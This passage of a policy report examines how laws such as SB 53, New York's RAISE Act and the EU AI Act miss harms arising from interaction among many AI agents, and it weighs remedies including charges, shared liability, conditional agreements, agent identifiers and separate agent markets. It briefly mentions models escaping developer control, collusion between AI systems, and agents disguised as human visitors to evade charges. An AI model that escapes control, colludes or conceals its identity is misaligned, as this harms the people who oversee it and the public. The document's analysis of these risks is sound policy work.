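Classifying harms by type can also hide the role of interaction. A comment recorded in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, describes multi-agent systems as "more a catalyst of other risks" than a risk of their own. If so, a database will list the resulting harm under cyberattack or misinformation, and counting the entries won't show that interaction between agents made it worse.

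### Laws that examine one model at a time

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, "arising from a single incident". The incident must involve a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) rewrote the state's RAISE Act with the same definition. The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

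Both laws exclude harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute", and in the archive example each firm's agents contributed only a thousandth of the traffic. The single-incident requirement excludes even more harm. If coordinated pricing added $25 a month to the rent of 3.4 million apartments, tenants would lose more than $1 billion a year without any incident. Neither law requires developers to cover how their models behave among other companies' models.

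European law goes further, as the table shows.

| Rule | Who must comply | What it requires about interaction |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | Nothing specific |
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" duties | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Assess and reduce the model's risks to society, which may include "interaction and tool use" and chain reactions |
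| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | The same providers | Consider other software that may contain the model, and possible collusion or failed coordination with other AI systems |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of systems for sensitive uses such as education and justice | Make the system resilient to errors that arise from its interaction with people or other systems |

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act sets duties that concern one provider's model. The law defines systemic risk as specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of such models, so a price rise caused by simple programs would not count. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) applies to models and not to the systems built from them, although providers who sign it agree to consider foreseeable uses in other software. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must always assess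 four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. They should consider interaction with other companies' systems as a source of risk, but it is not among the four.

The rule for high-risk systems protects a system from its surroundings, but preventing an emergent harm usually requires protecting the surroundings from the system. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Gardhouse and colleagues note that many companies that make tools for agents are neither model providers nor system providers, so the AI Act affects them mainly through other firms' contracts.

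All 50 vendors in the archive example could comply with all of these rules. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) finds that no European instrument requires a list of the risks that can arise when individually compliant parts form a larger system. Darius and colleagues made an early attempt at such a list with their scenarios for electricity grids and welfare. Gardhouse and colleagues propose that the EU's AI Office start by combining the information it already receives from separate companies, since no single company can see the whole system. The office had about 125 staff in late 2025, and the experts who led the drafting of the Code thought the whole team implementing the Act should have 200.

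These gaps are partly deliberate, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act are written for catastrophes and leave prices, jobs and news to other laws. But competition law generally requires an agreement, and product law generally requires a defective product, so a harm that involves neither can be left uncovered by both.

### How firms adapt to thresholds

Writing a rule for each part also gives firms a reason to change the parts. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) describes a hypothetical regulator that requires bias audits for high-risk hiring and credit systems. Firms respond by dividing each system into a filter, a recommender and a human review, each below the legal threshold. The audits find nothing wrong, but the parts discriminate in combination. Small firms that cannot afford the paperwork leave the market. Paz says this pattern occurs repeatedly but names no firm or country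 where it has.

A selection process can fail a test for discrimination even when each of its stages passes. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and each of three stages passes 50 per cent of the men and 45 per cent of the women. At each stage, women pass at 90 per cent of the men's rate, which satisfies the American rule of thumb that a rate below 80 per cent of the other group's suggests discrimination. After all three stages, 125 men and about 91 women remain, so the women's overall rate is only 73 per cent of the men's. Under the 1978 American guidelines that introduced the rule, employers were to look at the whole selection process first, which would reveal this disparity.

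Firms do respond to thresholds in other fields. In France, where many labour rules apply from 50 employees, economists have found unusually many firms with exactly 49. Paz recommends simulating how firms will respond before passing a rule, then monitoring results across the whole system instead of each part's compliance. A simulation can suggest evasions that the rule's drafters missed, but it cannot show which ones firms will choose.

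### Concentrated gains and diffuse losses

Even when people can see a harm, they may have little reason to fight it. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each lose a little. Suppose five firms each gain $20 million a year from a practice that costs 50 million people $4 each. The public loses $200 million and the firms gain $100 million, so stopping the practice would be worthwhile. But each firm could sensibly spend millions defending it, while few people would give up an afternoon to save $4.

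Data centres in the United States have together raised the cost of electricity far more than any one of them did alone. PJM runs the country's largest electricity market. Its independent monitor calculated in 2025 that existing and expected data centres had added $9.3 billion to the cost of securing enough generating capacity for the year from June 2025. This is about $139 for each of the 67 million people in the region, although businesses pay part of it.

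People may also depend on the system they want to oppose. A Turkish news site that objects to Google's ranking still needs readers to find it through Google, and a firm that lets an AI agent run its purchasing may no longer employ anyone who could do that work. A boycott therefore hurts the first to join, and most of them know it will.

Tenants who pay $25 a month too much in rent have no political fund comparable to those of AI companies and their investors. Leading the Future, a group of political funds backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour lighter regulation. Its first named target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly. By early 2026 Meta had set aside $65 million for state elections. The industry is divided, however, and Anthropic gave $20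 million to a group that opposes lighter regulation.

### Governments that compete for investment

Governments can weaken their rules to attract companies. More than 30 American states exempt data centres from sales tax. Texas expected its exemption to cost $130 million in 2025, then raised the estimate to $1 billion. A state that ended its exemption alone could lose projects to its neighbours, even if all the states would collect more tax by ending their exemptions together.

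It is harder to show that competition of this kind has weakened safety rules. The EU withdrew its planned AI Liability Directive in 2025 and postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems in 2026. Medsker and Virmani call this a regulatory retreat. A regulation published by EUR-Lex also extends concessions for small firms to somewhat larger ones. European officials wanted their companies to be more competitive, but the technical standards firms needed to comply were also late.

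New York is another mixed case. The earlier text of its RAISE Act prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*. The 2026 version drops that ban and follows California's approach of publication and reporting. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two states now require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. Fear of losing companies may explain the change, but so may lobbying or a wish for uniform rules. New York is still stricter on incident reporting, giving developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days.

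### Where resistance has worked

Local opposition to data centres has been unusually effective. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion in the following three months. Most of these projects were delayed rather than blocked. Opponents blocked $18 billion of the first $64 billion. Projects can also stall for other reasons.

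People who live beside a proposed site have a lot to lose from noise, water use and construction, so they organise. The developer also needs permission from one council, whose members depend on those residents' votes. People who pay slightly too much rent or see slightly angrier posts in their feeds each lose little, so they have less reason to organise, and the firms involved don't need permission from any one council that depends on their votes.

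Blocking a project in one place can move the problem to another. In August 2025 Tucson's city council unanimously refused to annex the site of a large data centre, denying it access to city water. The developer changed the cooling system to use less water and continued the project outside the city limits. Microsoft abandoned a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, that October after local protests, but said it would look for another nearby.

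A broader coalition won in Congress. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for years. State attorneys general and governors of both parties had objected, along with campaigners for children's safety. These groups already had staff and access to senators, so they could act for an unorganised public. But in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

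### Charging for an externality

Some remedies are meant to change the interaction itself, so that people pursuing their own objectives do less harm to others. Evidence about them is still limited. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) identifies coordination gaps that markets and voluntary standards do not close, but makes no policy recommendations.

The oldest remedy for an externality is to charge for it. Suppose the archive now rents extra computers to stay online, at a cost of $2 for every thousand pages that agents request. For a firm that has read nothing, additional pages are worth $6 per thousand, and this value falls steadily to zero as the firm approaches 6,000 pages an hour. The table shows each firm's hourly results.

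| Charge per thousand pages | Pages requested | Value to the firm | Cost to the archive | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | $18.00 | $12.00 | $6.00 |
| $2 | 4,000 | $16.00 | $8.00 | $8.00 |
| $4 | 2,000 | $10.00 | $4.00 | $6.00 |
| $5 | 1,000 | $5.50 | $2.00 | $3.50 |

The best charge equals the cost to the archive. At $2, firms give up only the pages that are worth less to them than they cost the archive, and total traffic falls to 4 million pages an hour, which the archive can serve without renting anything. A charge twice as high produces no net benefit, and anything higher does net harm. The table also shows why firms would resist even the correct charge. Each loses $10 an hour, because it gets $2 less value and pays $8, although the archive gains $12.

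A charge suits harms caused by competition because rivals must pay it too, so no firm falls behind by cutting back. In 2025 a utility in Ohio began to require new large data centres to pay for at least 85 per cent of the power they reserved, whether or not they used it. Requests then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13, which suggests that companies had reserved a lot of power they did not need because reserving it cost them little. In January 2025 New York City began charging drivers $9 to enter the busiest part of Manhattan, and about 11 per cent fewer vehicles entered the zone in the first year.

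Both charges apply to something that a meter or camera can count, but no such device exists for hostility on social media or lost influence over institutions. Firms may also evade a charge by making their agents look like human visitors or by moving to a place without one.

### Strict and shared liability

Liability makes a firm pay after the harm instead of before it. Under ordinary negligence law, the archive would have to show that someone was careless. *Strict liability* removes this requirement, but the archive would still have to show who caused the outage, and almost every defendant could reply that it would have happened without them.

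Courts can solve this by dividing the liability. If the outage cost $1 million, a court could charge each of the 50 vendors $20,000. The California Supreme Court did something similar in 1980 for women harmed by a drug that many companies had made. The women could not show whose pills their mothers had taken, so the court let them claim from the manufacturers according to market share. Or, under *joint and several liability*, the archive could collect the whole $1 million from one vendor, which would then have to recover the other vendors' shares from them. That gives rich vendors a strong reason to find out what the others are doing and to agree on traffic limits.

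The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 and makes producers of defective software strictly liable. Courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products connected to the software, and when several producers are liable for the same damage, a victim can claim the full amount from any of them. The directive comes closer to covering harm from interaction than anything in the AI Act. But it protects only individuals, mainly against injury and damage to their property or data, so the archive could not use it. It also requires the software to be defective, but in many emergent harms each program works as well as anyone could expect.

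Mukherjee and Chang propose a way for courts to assign shares of responsibility when AI systems are involved. A court would map how people, companies and AI systems affected one another, then examine each AI system's goals, ability to predict consequences and safety features as evidence of the choices people made. They illustrate the method with five worked examples, including an algorithmic cartel, but these don't test it.

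Allmendinger and colleagues' findings give some indirect support for liability, since companies seem to pay more attention to harms they can be sued for. Liability is likely to fail where each victim loses too little to bring a case, where the company responsible could not afford the damages, or where nobody broke a law. Shared liability could also discourage cautious, wealthy companies from taking part and leave the business to small ones with few assets to lose.

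### Promises that bind only if rivals sign

A conditional agreement, which takes effect only when every party has signed, removes the risk of being the only one to take precautions. Suppose ten sellers can each pay $3 a day to check their automated prices, and each seller that checks earns each of the ten an extra 50 cents a day. A seller that checks alone loses $2.50 a day. If all ten check, each gains $5 and pays $3, a net gain of $2. A seller can therefore sign the agreement without risking the $2.50 loss.

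The weakness is that any one seller can prevent the agreement by refusing to sign. The sellers could let it take effect with eight signatures, but then the eight who signed would gain $1 each and the two who didn't would gain $4 each, so every seller would prefer to be one of the two.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, addressed countries' reluctance to act alone. It took effect only after at least 11 countries, representing two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. The treaty also restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that had not joined, which made staying out costly. Almost every country eventually joined. Affordable substitutes helped a great deal, and inspectors could measure the production of chemicals more easily than they could check an AI developer's precautions.

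Such agreements could slow a race between developers more directly than the conditional promises some companies have made separately. Competition law is an obstacle because courts may be suspicious of any agreement between rivals to withhold something. That suspicion is reasonable when sellers meet to discuss their pricing software, so a regulator would probably have to approve the terms of an agreement between developers.

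### Identity and records for agents

If every agent carried an identifier for its vendor and user, the archive could limit each vendor's traffic and charge for it. Identifiers and records make charges and liability workable and help investigators trace a cascade, but they do little to change anyone's incentives by themselves.

Financial markets provide the best precedent. American regulators needed almost five months to explain the flash crash of 2010, partly because they had no single record of who had traded what. They required one in 2012, and brokers began reporting to it in 2020. Investigators can now trace an order across exchanges, but creating the record was slow and difficult even in an industry with licensed firms and a strong regulator. The open internet has no such licensing or regulator for AI agents, and a dishonest user has good reason to run one without an identifier.

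Records can also make some harms worse if rivals can read them. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that concrete makers had actually charged, hoping that buyers would bargain harder. The economists Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard found that prices rose by 15 to 20 per cent within a year, apparently because each firm could see when another undercut it. Pricing agents that read such records would notice a price cut even faster. Records of the agents' behaviour should therefore go to a regulator and not be published.

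### Separate markets for AI agents

The last remedy is meant to limit cascades. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents trade with one another in "sandboxes", markets partly separated from the ordinary economy. They classify these markets by whether they were designed or emerged on their own, and by their *permeability*, or how much events inside and outside affect each other. They expect that without a change of course, a large and highly permeable agent economy will emerge by accident, and that a crash in it could spread to the ordinary economy.

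One way to reduce permeability is to give agents their own currency, with some human oversight of its exchange for ordinary money. Suppose the exchanges convert at most $10 million an hour. If a fault makes agents try to exchange all their currency for dollars, only $5 million can leave in the first half-hour, which gives people time to look for the cause. Trading halts work on the same principle, but nobody has yet tested it on a large market of AI agents.

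The agents' economy can only be partly separated from the outside economy, because agents that could not buy anything from outside would be useless. A firm that kept its working budget in the agents' currency would still lose the money in a crash. Limits on exchanging that currency could even start a panic, as limits on bank withdrawals sometimes do, because owners who expect the exchanges to close have a reason to take their money out early.

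Tomašev and colleagues also point out that no single actor controls permeability. It results from the choices of everyone who connects agents to the ordinary economy, so reducing it requires collective action. A platform that let agents pay directly in dollars would be more convenient than one that kept agent markets separate, and could draw users away until those markets handled too little of the trading to protect anyone.
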